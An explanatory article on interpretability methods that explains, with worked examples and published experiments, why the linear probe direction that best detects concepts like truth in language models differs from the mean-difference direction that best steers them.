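# Why the Direction That Best Detects a Concept in a Language Model Often Does Not Steer It Best

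## What do probing and steering each ask of a direction?

In probing, a researcher looks for a direction among a language model's internal vectors that indicates whether a concept is present, such as the truth of a statement or the sentiment of a review. In steering, the researcher pushes those vectors along a direction while the model runs, in order to change its output. The best direction for probing is often not the best one for steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and in every case the direction that detected the concept best was different from the one that steered best. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference, which is the average vector of examples with the concept minus the average vector of examples without it.

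### Hidden states and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token as a running total, called the residual stream, of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, where it stays unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

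The hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one token after one layer. In Llama-2-7B, a small model that many of these experiments use, the hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers.

One of the prompts in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) includes the false statement "The city of Hanoi is in Poland". The model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at "Hanoi" can't depend on "Poland". Only a hidden state at the end of the sentence can carry information about whether the whole statement is true, so researchers who study truth usually take the hidden state at the last word or the full stop.

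Truth doesn't have to correspond to any single one of the 4,096 numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, the model would behave exactly as before, so the individual coordinates have no special status. A direction is a pattern across all of them. The idea that models represent properties of their input as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) investigated sentiment as one instance of it in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. If the hypothesis holds for truth, moving a hidden state one way along some line would make it more like the state of a true statement, and moving it the other way would make it more like the state of a false one.

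### What a probe does

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state $h$ by the matching number in a fixed weight vector $w$ and adds up the results. This sum, the dot product of $h$ and $w$, is the probe's score, and a high score counts as evidence that the concept is present.

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, and the Hanoi statement produced $h = (1, 2)$ while "The city of Paris is in France" produced $(5, 3)$. A probe with weights $w = (2, -1)$ gives the false Hanoi statement a score of $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 0$ and the true Paris statement a higher score of 7.

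The weights have to come from labeled examples, and the commonest way of finding them is logistic regression. It converts the score into a probability that the statement is true, and adjusts $w$ and an offset $b$ until those probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. With labels $y_i = +1$ for true and $-1$ for false, the quantity to minimize over $n$ examples is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

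The first term is small when each example falls on the correct side by a wide margin. The second is a penalty on long weight vectors, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the penalty matters for language models in particular. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates and researchers often have few labeled examples, so some weight vector can usually separate the two classes perfectly or almost perfectly. Without the penalty, doubling the length of a vector that separates them perfectly would always lower the first term, so the fit would never settle on a finite answer.

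Researchers judge a probe on examples they did not use to fit it. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If two true statements score 7 and 3 and two false ones score 4 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A probe that scores at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

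AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) give this as a reason for preferring it to accuracy, which requires a cut-off between "true" and "false". A cut-off that suits one kind of probe is meaningless for another whose scores are on a different scale. The length of $w$ is therefore irrelevant to detection. Multiplying the weights in the example by ten raises the Paris statement's score to 70 and leaves the Hanoi statement's at 0, but no pair changes order, so the AUROC stays the same.

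### The mean difference

There is a simpler way to get a direction out of the same labeled examples. Average the hidden states of the true statements, average those of the false statements, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_1 - \mu_0 ,$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average with the concept and $\mu_0$ the average without it. Papers also call this vector mass-mean, difference-in-means or DiffMean. If true statements average $(4, 3)$ in the two-coordinate example and false ones average $(2, 2)$, then $v = (2, 1)$.

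Computing the mean difference doesn't require an optimizer. When the examples come in matched pairs, such as one statement placing Hanoi in Poland and another placing it in Vietnam, the subtraction also cancels whatever the members of each pair have in common. The mean difference $v$ can also act as a probe, with $v \cdot h$ as its score. But it ignores how widely the examples scatter around their averages, which logistic regression takes into account because every example contributes to its loss. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) draws this contrast and notes that the logistic direction can separate the classes better when their means don't separate them well.

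Among all directions of equal length, the mean difference puts the greatest distance between the two class averages. A classifier needs that distance to be large compared with the scatter within each class, which generally requires a different direction (the Fisher discriminant, when the scatter has the same shape in both classes). The literature sometimes blurs these two kinds of separation. For example, *Selective Steering* (2026), which calls the mean difference the most established method for building steering vectors, describes it as the direction that "maximally separates the two classes", which is right in the first sense but generally not in the second.

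### What steering and ablation do

In additive steering, the researcher runs the model up to a chosen layer, replaces the hidden state $h$ with

$$h + a\,v ,$$

and lets the remaining layers continue from there. The number $a$ is the steering strength. With $a = 1$ and the mean difference from the example, the hidden state of the Hanoi statement moves from $(1, 2)$ to $(3, 3)$. To find out whether that made any difference, one can end the prompt with "This statement is:" and compare the probabilities the model gives to TRUE and FALSE with and without the edit. If the edit worked as intended, the model now treats the claim about Poland more as it would treat a true one.

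The recipe leaves open where to add the vector and how strongly. Marks and Tegmark alter a small group of hidden states near the end of the statement, whereas Bajwa and Poesio add their vectors at every token position. Too little strength has no noticeable effect, and too much ruins the text. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified transformer that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak as the strength grows and then falls. Tokens that belong to the target concept peak at higher strengths than the others, so there can be a range of strengths in which the concept becomes more likely and the output has not yet collapsed onto a few words.

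The length of a steering vector therefore matters, unlike the length of a probe. Adding ten times the mean difference would move the Hanoi state to $(21, 12)$, far from any state that an ordinary sentence produces. A fair comparison of two steering directions must put them on a common scale. Sadeghi and Becker give every direction length one and set the size of the push as a fraction of the hidden state's length. They then compare directions at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

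Ablation removes a direction. With $\hat v$ standing for $v$ shrunk to length one, the edit is

$$h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v ,$$

which deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) sets out a version that does this at every token and every layer, so that later layers can't put the component back. The Hanoi state becomes $(-0.6, 1.2)$, whose dot product with $v$ is zero. Since the formula uses only the direction of $v$, there is no strength to choose.

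Addition tests whether more of a component is enough to produce a behavior, and ablation tests whether the behavior depended on that component. Ablation sets the component to zero, which is not necessarily a neutral value. In the example, the average true statement has a dot product of 11 with $v$ and the average false statement has 6, so ablation leaves every statement further toward the false side than a typical false one. Researchers face the same problem when they ablate whole parts of a model, and Tigges and colleagues list zero and the average over some dataset as two usual replacements.

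### Reading a state and changing it

A probe reads a model's hidden states without changing them. One could run the model once over a few thousand statements, save the hidden states, and then fit and test any number of probes without running it again. Testing a probe means measuring how well its scores rank states that the model has already produced. Steering can't be tested this way, because the result depends on what the later layers do with an altered state, and finding that out requires running them.

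To steer with a probe, one has to choose a length for its weight vector, since the original length is arbitrary. Marks and Tegmark scale each direction so that adding it gives the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. In the example, the probe $w = (2, -1)$ gives the average false statement a score of 2 and the average true statement a score of 5. Adding either the mean difference $(2, 1)$ or the rescaled probe $(1.2, -0.6)$ closes this gap. But the mean difference moves the average false state to the average true state, $(4, 3)$, while the rescaled probe moves it to $(3.2, 1.4)$, a different state with the same score. The later layers receive the whole vector, not the score, so they may well respond differently to the two edits.

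A probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, even though both are lists of 4,096 numbers. Sadeghi and Becker describe a steering direction as a displacement of the hidden state, and a probe as a function that turns a hidden state into a score. The two change differently when the units change. If the first coordinate were recorded in units ten times smaller, all its values would be ten times larger. The first entry of a displacement would also grow tenfold, but the first weight of a probe would have to shrink tenfold to keep the scores the same. Using a probe's weights as a displacement therefore gives an edit that depends on the units of measurement, and the probe's accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model's units are the right ones.

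Detection can also succeed when the model doesn't use the direction, and Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) start from this possibility in *Pretty Linear Liars*. A direction's steering effect isn't fixed. Shafran and Geva (2026) argue in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* that this effect depends on the combination of the direction, the text the model is processing and the computation still to come.

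The distinction matters in practice because researchers often use the same direction for both jobs. Sadeghi and Becker cite the "reading vector" of representation engineering, an influential family of methods for monitoring and controlling models, as a direction that researchers find by probing and then use for steering. Gao and colleagues describe "probe-then-steer" pipelines, in which researchers train a probe, take its normalized weights as the concept's vector and add that vector to the hidden state. This reuse is attractive for safety work, where researchers might use the same direction to detect deception and then suppress it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate probe need not give a more reliable steering vector, and they also want the direction to stay stable when the training data change a little. But they still choose the strength of the penalty, and therefore the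 direction they add to the model, by how accurately the probe classifies held-out examples.

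## How did experiments on truth first show the gap?

Two papers from 2023 gave early reasons to doubt that a probe's weights make a good steering vector. Both studied truth and compared the probe's direction with the mean difference computed from the same labeled examples. The mean difference steered better in both, but the papers used different rules to set the steering strength, and those rules affect how much of the gap one should attribute to direction alone.

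### Shifting attention heads on TruthfulQA

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues tried to make LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, answer questions more truthfully. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. Each question comes with lists of true and false answers.

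Li and colleagues edited attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and each head produces a vector of 128 numbers, which the layer transforms and adds to the residual stream. They joined each question to one of its answers, saved every head's vector at the last token, and fitted one linear probe per head to separate true answers from false ones. The best probe classified 83.3% of held-out examples correctly, where guessing would get about 50%.

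The probes first served to choose where to intervene. Li and colleagues ranked the heads by probe accuracy and edited only those near the top. While the model wrote its answer, they changed each selected head's vector $x$ to

$$x + \alpha\, s\, u ,$$

where $u$ is a direction of length one, $s$ is the standard deviation of that head's vectors along $u$, and $\alpha$ is the strength. A strength of 15 therefore moves a head by 15 standard deviations, far outside its usual range.

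They tried four choices of $u$: a random direction, the probe's weights, the mean difference, and a direction from contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS looks for a score that is opposite for paired true and false answers, without using labels for which is true. They tuned the strength separately for each direction. The main score combines how often the answers are true with how often they are informative, because a model could otherwise score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. The last column shows how much each edit changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes.

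| Direction | Strength | True and informative (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 30.5 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3 | 0.27 |

The mean difference raised the score by 11.8 points, while the probe's weights raised it by 4.3, only slightly more than CCS did. So the probes were useful for finding heads where steering works, but their weights were much less effective than the mean difference for steering those heads. Li and colleagues went on to use the mean difference, and their method raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

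At its best strength, the mean difference changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than four times as much as the probe's weights did. But Li and colleagues tuned the strength of each direction separately, so their search could have selected a larger edit along the probe's weights if that had scored better. The table therefore compares the best result they obtained with each direction, which is what matters to someone who only wants truthful answers. It doesn't show how the directions would compare if both had to disturb the model by the same amount.

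### Simple statements and a TRUE/FALSE answer

TruthfulQA is not well suited to finding a representation of truth, because its questions are deliberately misleading. A vector that improves the answers might make the model answer more cautiously or repeat common beliefs less often, and have little to do with truth itself. Marks and Tegmark instead wrote short, clearly true or false statements about facts the models had very probably learned.

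The experiments used LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The most relevant training set, "cities", has 1,496 statements of the form "The city of Baghdad is in China", half of them true. A second set negates each of these with "not". The steering test used 354 statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as the false statement "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", so a direction from "cities" had to work on a different subject.

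To find out which hidden states to edit, the researchers gave the model a prompt with three statements about cities. The first two, that Tokyo is in Japan and that Hanoi is in Poland, are correctly labeled TRUE and FALSE. The third is that Chicago is in Canada, and the model has to supply the label.

They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and saved all its hidden states. Back in the Chicago version, they replaced one hidden state at a time with its Toronto counterpart and recorded how much the model's answer moved toward TRUE. Replacing hidden states in three groups moved the answer. The first group was at the city's name, and probably holds the identity of the city. The second was at the very end of the prompt, where the model's answer is already determined. The third was in between, at the last word of the statement and the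 full stop after it, in several consecutive middle layers. Since this third group comes after the complete statement and affects the answer, Marks and Tegmark took it to hold the statement's truth value.

They fitted their probes at the full stop of each statement, in the last layer of this middle group (layer 15 in the 13B model), using statements without examples or a TRUE/FALSE question. For the steering test, they put each Spanish statement at the end of a prompt like the one above, with Spanish examples, and added the vector to every hidden state in the middle group.

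The readout is the probability difference $PD = P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ for the next word. Let $PD^+$ be its average over true statements and $PD^-$ its average over false ones, both without any edit, and let $PD^-_*$ be the average over false statements with the vector added. The normalized indirect effect is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-} .$$

Suppose true statements average 0.6 and false ones −0.4. If the edit raises the false statements' average to 0.37, it has covered 0.77 of the 1.0 gap, so the NIE is 0.77. An NIE of 0 means the edit had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model calls false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The opposite test subtracted the vector from true statements and measured how far the answers moved toward the false average, as a share of the same gap.

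The NIE can exceed 1. In an earlier version of the paper, which also tested the original LLaMA-13B, one mean difference reached an NIE of 1.41 in the true-to-false test. The model had given true statements an average probability of 77% for TRUE. After the edit it gave them 92% for FALSE, so it favored FALSE more strongly for these statements than for ordinary false ones.

### The size of the gap

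With "cities" as the training set, the NIEs in the final version of the paper were as follows.

| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

On the 13B model, the mean difference had about six times the effect of the logistic regression direction in one test and almost five times in the other, although the two probes had similar accuracy on the Spanish statements. The mean difference was less accurate only on the 7B model, which isn't in the table. The 13B result therefore shows that two directions can detect truth about equally well and steer very differently, but not that the more accurate probe steers worse.

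On the 70B model the gap nearly disappears, and logistic regression does better in the true-to-false test. It's hard to say why. The swapping experiment's results were also less consistent for this model. Truth information gathered at the end of statements about cities but not at the end of the Spanish ones, so it's less clear that the edits were in the right place. Two model sizes aren't enough to establish that the gap shrinks with scale.

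The training data also mattered. In the earlier version of the paper, a logistic regression direction trained on "cities" alone had NIEs of 0.21 and 0.24 on LLaMA-2-13B. Adding the negated statements to the training set raised these to 0.37 and 0.69. The mean difference direction improved less, from 0.77 and 0.81 to 0.85 and 0.95. The true statements in "cities" pair names that often occur together, like Paris and France, so a probe can use that association instead of truth. Negation breaks the link, because "The city of Paris is not in France" pairs the same names and is false. Much of the logistic regression direction's weakness in the true-to-false test therefore came from its training data.

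Marks and Tegmark attribute the remaining difference to other features whose directions are not at right angles to the truth direction, because logistic regression tilts its weights to avoid those features.

### The vector that classified poorly and steered well

To check that their directions weren't just tracking how probable a text is, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely" from 10,000 passages with no factual claims the experiment could score. A model wrote each passage, ending it with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. The difference between the mean hidden states of the two kinds of passage classified true and false statements poorly, but adding it to the 13B model's hidden states produced NIEs of 0.70 and 0.54, several times those of the direction logistic regression found when trained on true and false statements.

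The choice of test statements explains at least some of this. In the Spanish set, the truth of a statement correlates at 0.95 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns it. A true translation is nearly always the more probable text. If the vector makes the later layers process a statement as more probable, and the examples in the prompt label probable statements TRUE, the model could reasonably answer TRUE even if the vector carried nothing specific to truth.

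Evidence from other models makes this more believable. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that a vector for the plausibility of a conclusion could change a model's judgment of whether an argument is logically valid, and that a vector for validity could change its judgment of plausibility. This held in the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families. Every model except Qwen3-4B had at least one layer where the transfer was strong, with a steering power above 0.75, and Qwen3-4B still reached about 0.5.

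*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more direct confusion between correct and probable answers in Gemma-3-4B. A fixed vector built to favor correct answers to multiple-choice questions instead favored whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong.

A large NIE on the Spanish statements therefore shows that a vector shifts the model's TRUE/FALSE answer, but not that the vector represents truth. Negated Spanish statements would test the "likely" vector better. Their truth and probability have a correlation of −0.89, so a vector for truth and a vector for probability should have different effects on them.

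The result is also a reason not to use a direction's accuracy to predict its effect. A direction can rank statements badly because the hidden states vary along it for many reasons unrelated to truth. Later layers can still respond when someone adds a large multiple of that direction to the hidden states.

### How hard did each vector push?

Marks and Tegmark's scaling rule creates a problem for the 13B comparison, regardless of what the directions represent. They scale each vector to close the gap between the class averages on its own probe's score, which gives the probe's vector a shorter push.

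Let $v = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ be the mean difference, $\hat w$ the probe's weight vector shrunk to length one, and $\varphi$ the angle between them. The steering vector has to be some multiple $c\,\hat w$ of the probe's direction, and the scaling rule requires

$$\hat w \cdot (\mu_0 + c\,\hat w) = \hat w \cdot \mu_1 .$$

Since $\hat w \cdot \hat w = 1$, this gives

$$c = \hat w \cdot v = \lVert v \rVert \cos\varphi .$$

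So the probe's vector is only $\cos\varphi$ times as long as the mean difference. It also points in a different direction, and only a fraction $\cos\varphi$ of its length lies along $v$. The component of the push along the mean difference is therefore

$$c\,\cos\varphi = \lVert v \rVert \cos^2\varphi .$$

The same rule leaves the mean difference at full length, because its angle with itself is zero. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the probe $(2, -1)$ and the mean difference $(2, 1)$ have a cosine of 0.6, so the rule shortens the probe to $(1.2, -0.6)$. This rescaled probe is 60% as long as the mean difference, but adding it moves the state only 36% as far in the mean difference's direction as adding the mean difference does.

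In real models the angle is wider. Sadeghi and Becker measured cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 between the mean difference and directions at the probe end of their range. At those angles, the scaling rule would give the probe's vector 6% to 21% of the mean difference's push along $v$. They used newer models than LLaMA-2 and computed their probes with a formula instead of logistic regression, so these cosines are only a guide to what the angle might have been in the 2023 experiment.

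A rough calculation shows that the problem could be large. It assumes that the model responds only to the component along $v$ and in proportion to it. The ratio of the probe's NIE to the mean difference's on the 13B model should then equal $\cos^2\varphi$. The observed ratios are $0.13/0.77 \approx 0.17$ and $0.19/0.90 \approx 0.21$, which correspond to cosines of about 0.41 and 0.46, within the range that Sadeghi and Becker found. If the probe's vector had been as long as the mean difference, the ratio would have been $\cos\varphi$ instead of $\cos^2\varphi$, and the probe's NIEs would have been roughly 0.32 and 0.41. They would still have been smaller than the mean difference's, but by a factor of a little over two instead of five or six.

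The assumption of proportional response is doubtful because probabilities flatten out as they approach 0 or 1, and the edit can be large. Marks and Tegmark add the vector at several layers in a row, and in the residual stream these additions can accumulate to several times the distance between the class averages. This lengthens both vectors by the same factor, but a strong push along $v$ may already have reached the flat part of the curve. The same flattening could help explain the 70B results, where one of the ratios is above 1 and so can't be the square of any cosine. Alternatively, the two directions may lie closer together in that model, or the part of the probe's vector at right angles to $v$ may also steer the model.

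The scaling rule can still test whether the model's answer depends on the hidden state only through the probe's score. If it did, adding the rescaled probe would make an average false statement equivalent to an average true one, however short the vector was, and the NIE should be near 1. On the 13B model it was 0.13, so that model's later layers must respond to something that this probe's score leaves out. The experiment can't show how much more effective the mean difference is as a direction, because its vector was also longer.

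A vector's length can affect how strongly it steers a good deal, even among vectors built in the same way. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, some sets of source questions produced longer steering vectors than others, and making the vectors equal in length removed much of the difference in their steering strength. Sadeghi and Becker later controlled for the amount of steering applied by comparing directions when they had equal side effects on unrelated text. The best truthfulness probe still steered less strongly than the mean difference in all three of their models.

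## Why does the most accurate linear classifier not point along the difference between the classes?

A linear probe's score reflects all variation along its weight vector, including variation unrelated to the concept. If examples of the same class differ a lot in some direction, that variation makes the scores noisier. The probe can become more accurate by tilting its weight vector away from that direction, whereas the difference between the class means does not depend on how much examples vary within each class.

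Marks and Tegmark describe a simple case in which true statements differ from false ones by a fixed shift along a truth direction, and statements also vary in another feature unrelated to truth. In their "cities" dataset, this feature could be the city's fame. Each city appears in one true and one false statement, so famous cities are equally common in both classes. Subtracting one class average from the other therefore cancels the effect of fame, and the mean difference points along the truth direction.

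Individual statements still differ in fame. If the fame direction isn't at right angles to the truth direction, a true statement about a famous city gets a different score along the truth direction from a true statement about an obscure one. Logistic regression reduces this interference by turning its weights away from the fame direction, which also turns them away from the truth direction.

Such overlaps are probably common. A space of 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Marks and Tegmark cite on this point, networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap.

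### The Fisher discriminant

How far a probe should tilt depends on the scatter within each class, which the within-class covariance $S$ measures. $S$ is a square table with one row and one column for each coordinate of the hidden state. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average, over all examples, of the product of coordinates $i$ and $j$ after subtracting the class average from each hidden state. For any weight vector $w$, $w^\top S w$ is the variance of the probe's scores within a class.

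With $v$ again standing for the mean difference, the average scores of the two classes are $w \cdot v$ apart. The Fisher discriminant is the direction for which this distance is largest compared with the scatter, that is, the $w$ that maximizes

$$\frac{(w \cdot v)^2}{w^\top S w} .$$

The length of $w$ again makes no difference, so one can hold $w \cdot v$ fixed and look for the smallest variance. At that minimum, the gradient of the variance, $2Sw$, must be parallel to the gradient of $w \cdot v$, which is $v$. So $Sw$ is a multiple of $v$, and

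$$w \propto S^{-1} v .$$

The scatter of hidden states within a class has perpendicular axes, like the long and short axes of an ellipse. Multiplying $v$ by $S^{-1}$ divides its component along each axis by the variance along that axis. This shrinks the components along axes where examples of the same class are widely scattered, relative to those along axes where the examples are close together.

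The result is parallel to $v$ only if $v$ lies along one of the axes, or if all the axes on which it has a component have the same variance. For example, a fame direction at right angles to the truth direction would cause no tilt. In a hidden state with thousands of coordinates and many overlapping features, the mean difference would line up like this only by coincidence.

### A two-dimensional example

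Suppose the mean difference is $v = (2, 0)$, so truth changes only the first coordinate. Fame varies along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ with a variance of 4 and is unrelated to truth. There is also random noise with a variance of 0.25 in every direction. The within-class covariance is

$$S = 4\begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.69 & 1.92 \\ 1.92 & 2.81 \end{pmatrix} .$$

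The long axis of the scatter is the fame direction, with a variance of 4.25. The short axis is perpendicular to it, along $(0.8, -0.6)$, and has only the noise variance of 0.25. The mean difference has a component of 1.2 along the long axis and 1.6 along the short one. Dividing each component by the variance along its axis gives 0.28 and 6.4, so the short axis contributes far more to the result. Adding the two components gives $(5.29, -3.61)$, or $(0.83, -0.56)$ when scaled to length one. This is the Fisher discriminant, which is 34 degrees from the mean difference.

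To see how much the tilt improves detection, assume the scatter is Gaussian (bell-shaped). Take the score of a random true statement and subtract the score of a random false one. The result has an average of $w \cdot v$ and a variance of $2\,w^\top S w$, and the AUROC is the probability that it is positive:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot v}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top S w}}\right) ,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

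| Direction | Distance between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.862 |
| Fisher discriminant, (0.83, −0.56) | 1.65 | 0.51 | 0.989 |
| At right angles to fame, (0.80, −0.60) | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.988 |

The mean difference puts about one true-false pair in seven in the wrong order, compared with about one in ninety for the discriminant. The discriminant reduces the distance between the class averages by about a sixth, but it reduces the scatter by more than half. Turning it another two and a half degrees would remove fame from the score completely, but would separate the classes very slightly less well, because the distance would shrink by a slightly larger proportion than the scatter.

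The tilt in this example comes entirely from the correlation between the two coordinates. Shuffling the second coordinate among the true statements, and separately among the false ones, would remove that correlation. The class averages and the variance of each coordinate would stay the same, but the off-diagonal entries of $S$ would become zero, and the discriminant would point along $(1, 0)$, like the mean difference. If the mean difference involved both coordinates, the two directions could still differ after shuffling, because the discriminant would divide each entry of the mean difference by the variance of that coordinate.

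### When does a trained probe find the discriminant?

Most probes come from logistic regression, which never computes $S$. It arrives at the same direction if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and there is ample data. In that case, the log of the ratio between the two class densities is

$$\log \frac{p(h \mid \text{true})}{p(h \mid \text{false})} = v^\top S^{-1} h + \text{constant} .$$

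When the covariances are equal, the quadratic terms in the two densities are identical and cancel in the log odds, leaving a linear function of $h$ whose weights are the Fisher discriminant. Logistic regression assumes that the log odds are linear in $h$, which is exactly true here. Marks and Tegmark prove that its loss, averaged over the whole distribution, is lowest in the Fisher direction. Sadeghi and Becker add that no other score, linear or not, can have a higher AUROC in this case.

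If the classes have different covariances, the quadratic terms don't cancel, and the best boundary between the classes is curved. The Fisher discriminant still maximizes the distance between the class means relative to the scatter within the classes, but logistic regression may give a different direction.

The other condition, ample data, often fails for language models, where a probe can usually separate its few training examples perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker note that as the penalty on the weights shrinks toward zero, a logistic probe then tends toward the maximum-margin separator. This boundary leaves the widest gap between the two classes and depends only on the examples closest to it, not on the covariance as a whole. Marks and Tegmark use this version of logistic regression in their argument about overlapping features.

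The maximum-margin separator tilts for a similar reason. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) analyzed the width of the gap for Gaussian scatter. On average, the gap equals the distance between the class averages minus how far the most extreme examples in each class reach from their average toward the other class. That reach is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores and increases with the number of examples. With enough examples, a direction with less scatter therefore leaves a wider gap, even if its class averages are a little closer together. In practice, the direction also depends on which examples the researcher happens to have, and a small sample can distort it badly.

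A tilt that improves detection on one dataset needn't improve it on another, because $S$ describes the scatter in the data it was computed from. For example, correcting for the fame of cities doesn't help a probe classify statements about Spanish vocabulary. Marks and Tegmark therefore multiply the mean difference by $S^{-1}$ when they test on held-out statements from the training dataset, and use the plain mean difference on every other dataset.

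### Filters and patterns in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers faced this distinction a decade before the experiments on truth. They often train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors, but the weights may not show where a mental process takes place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A computer interface for a paralyzed patient has to extract a brain signal as accurately as possible, so it needs a good classifier. But the classifier's weights could point to the wrong place for a surgeon who has to know where the signal comes from before deciding where to cut.

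Their simplest example has two channels. One records the signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the heartbeat channel from the mixed one recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are $(1, -1)$. The heartbeat channel gets as much weight as the mixed channel, although it contains none of the signal.

The uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the class averages differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The Fisher discriminant's weights are proportional to $(1, 2)$. Its scores have a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and almost zero for channel 2 alone.

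Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, because it extracts a signal from the data. They contrast it with a pattern, which describes how the data change when the signal changes. In the heartbeat example, the filter is $(1, -1)$ and the pattern is $(1, 0)$, because a stronger signal raises only the first channel. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress the noise, so its weights depend on both.

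They also give a formula for converting a filter into a pattern. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the data with both classes pooled, the pattern that belongs to a filter $w$ is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w} .$$

Each entry of $a$ measures how much one coordinate changes, on average, when the score $w \cdot h$ rises by one. Multiplying by the covariance also corrects the mismatch of units between a probe and a displacement, because each entry of $a$ scales with the values of its coordinate.

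For the Fisher discriminant, the pattern is the mean difference. The pooled covariance consists of the scatter within the classes plus the spread between their averages, $\Sigma = S + \pi(1-\pi)\,v v^\top$, where $\pi$ is the share of examples that have the concept. Multiplying this by $S^{-1}v$ gives

$$\Sigma S^{-1} v = \left(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\, v^\top S^{-1} v\right) v .$$

The bracket is a number, so the right-hand side is a multiple of $v$. In the two-dimensional example with equal numbers of true and false statements, the bracket is 3.64 and the product is $(7.29, 0)$. The second weight, which was negative to cancel the influence of fame, is now zero.

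The identity is exact for the Fisher discriminant but only approximate for most trained probes. Haufe and colleagues note that the equivalence no longer holds when the weights are penalized or the loss is not squared error. Someone who has labeled examples can compute the mean difference directly, so the conversion is more useful for explaining that the best probe is the filter for a signal and the mean difference is the pattern of that same signal.

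To test how misleading filters can be, Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels in an eight-by-eight grid, with a signal in the two left corners and a much stronger distractor in the two upper corners. Over 100 simulated datasets, the weights of an unpenalized classifier had an average correlation of only 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. Penalties raised this to between 0.65 and 0.76. The patterns calculated from the same classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. All the filters put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal, and did so consistently enough that those weights would have been statistically significant.

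Real recordings, unlike simulations, have no known answer, so Haufe and colleagues used an indirect check for electrical recordings from the scalp. A single source in the brain produces a predictable spread of voltages across the electrodes. They extracted five rhythmic signals from one person at rest and compared each filter and pattern with the spread from the best-fitting single source. The patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with that spread, while the filters had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56.

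### The same problem in image classifiers

Pahde and colleagues applied the distinction to neural networks that classify images. Researchers often represent a concept in these networks, such as a band-aid in a photograph of skin, by a direction called a concept activation vector, which they usually take from the weights of a linear classifier. Pahde and colleagues proposed using the pattern instead. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the mean difference.

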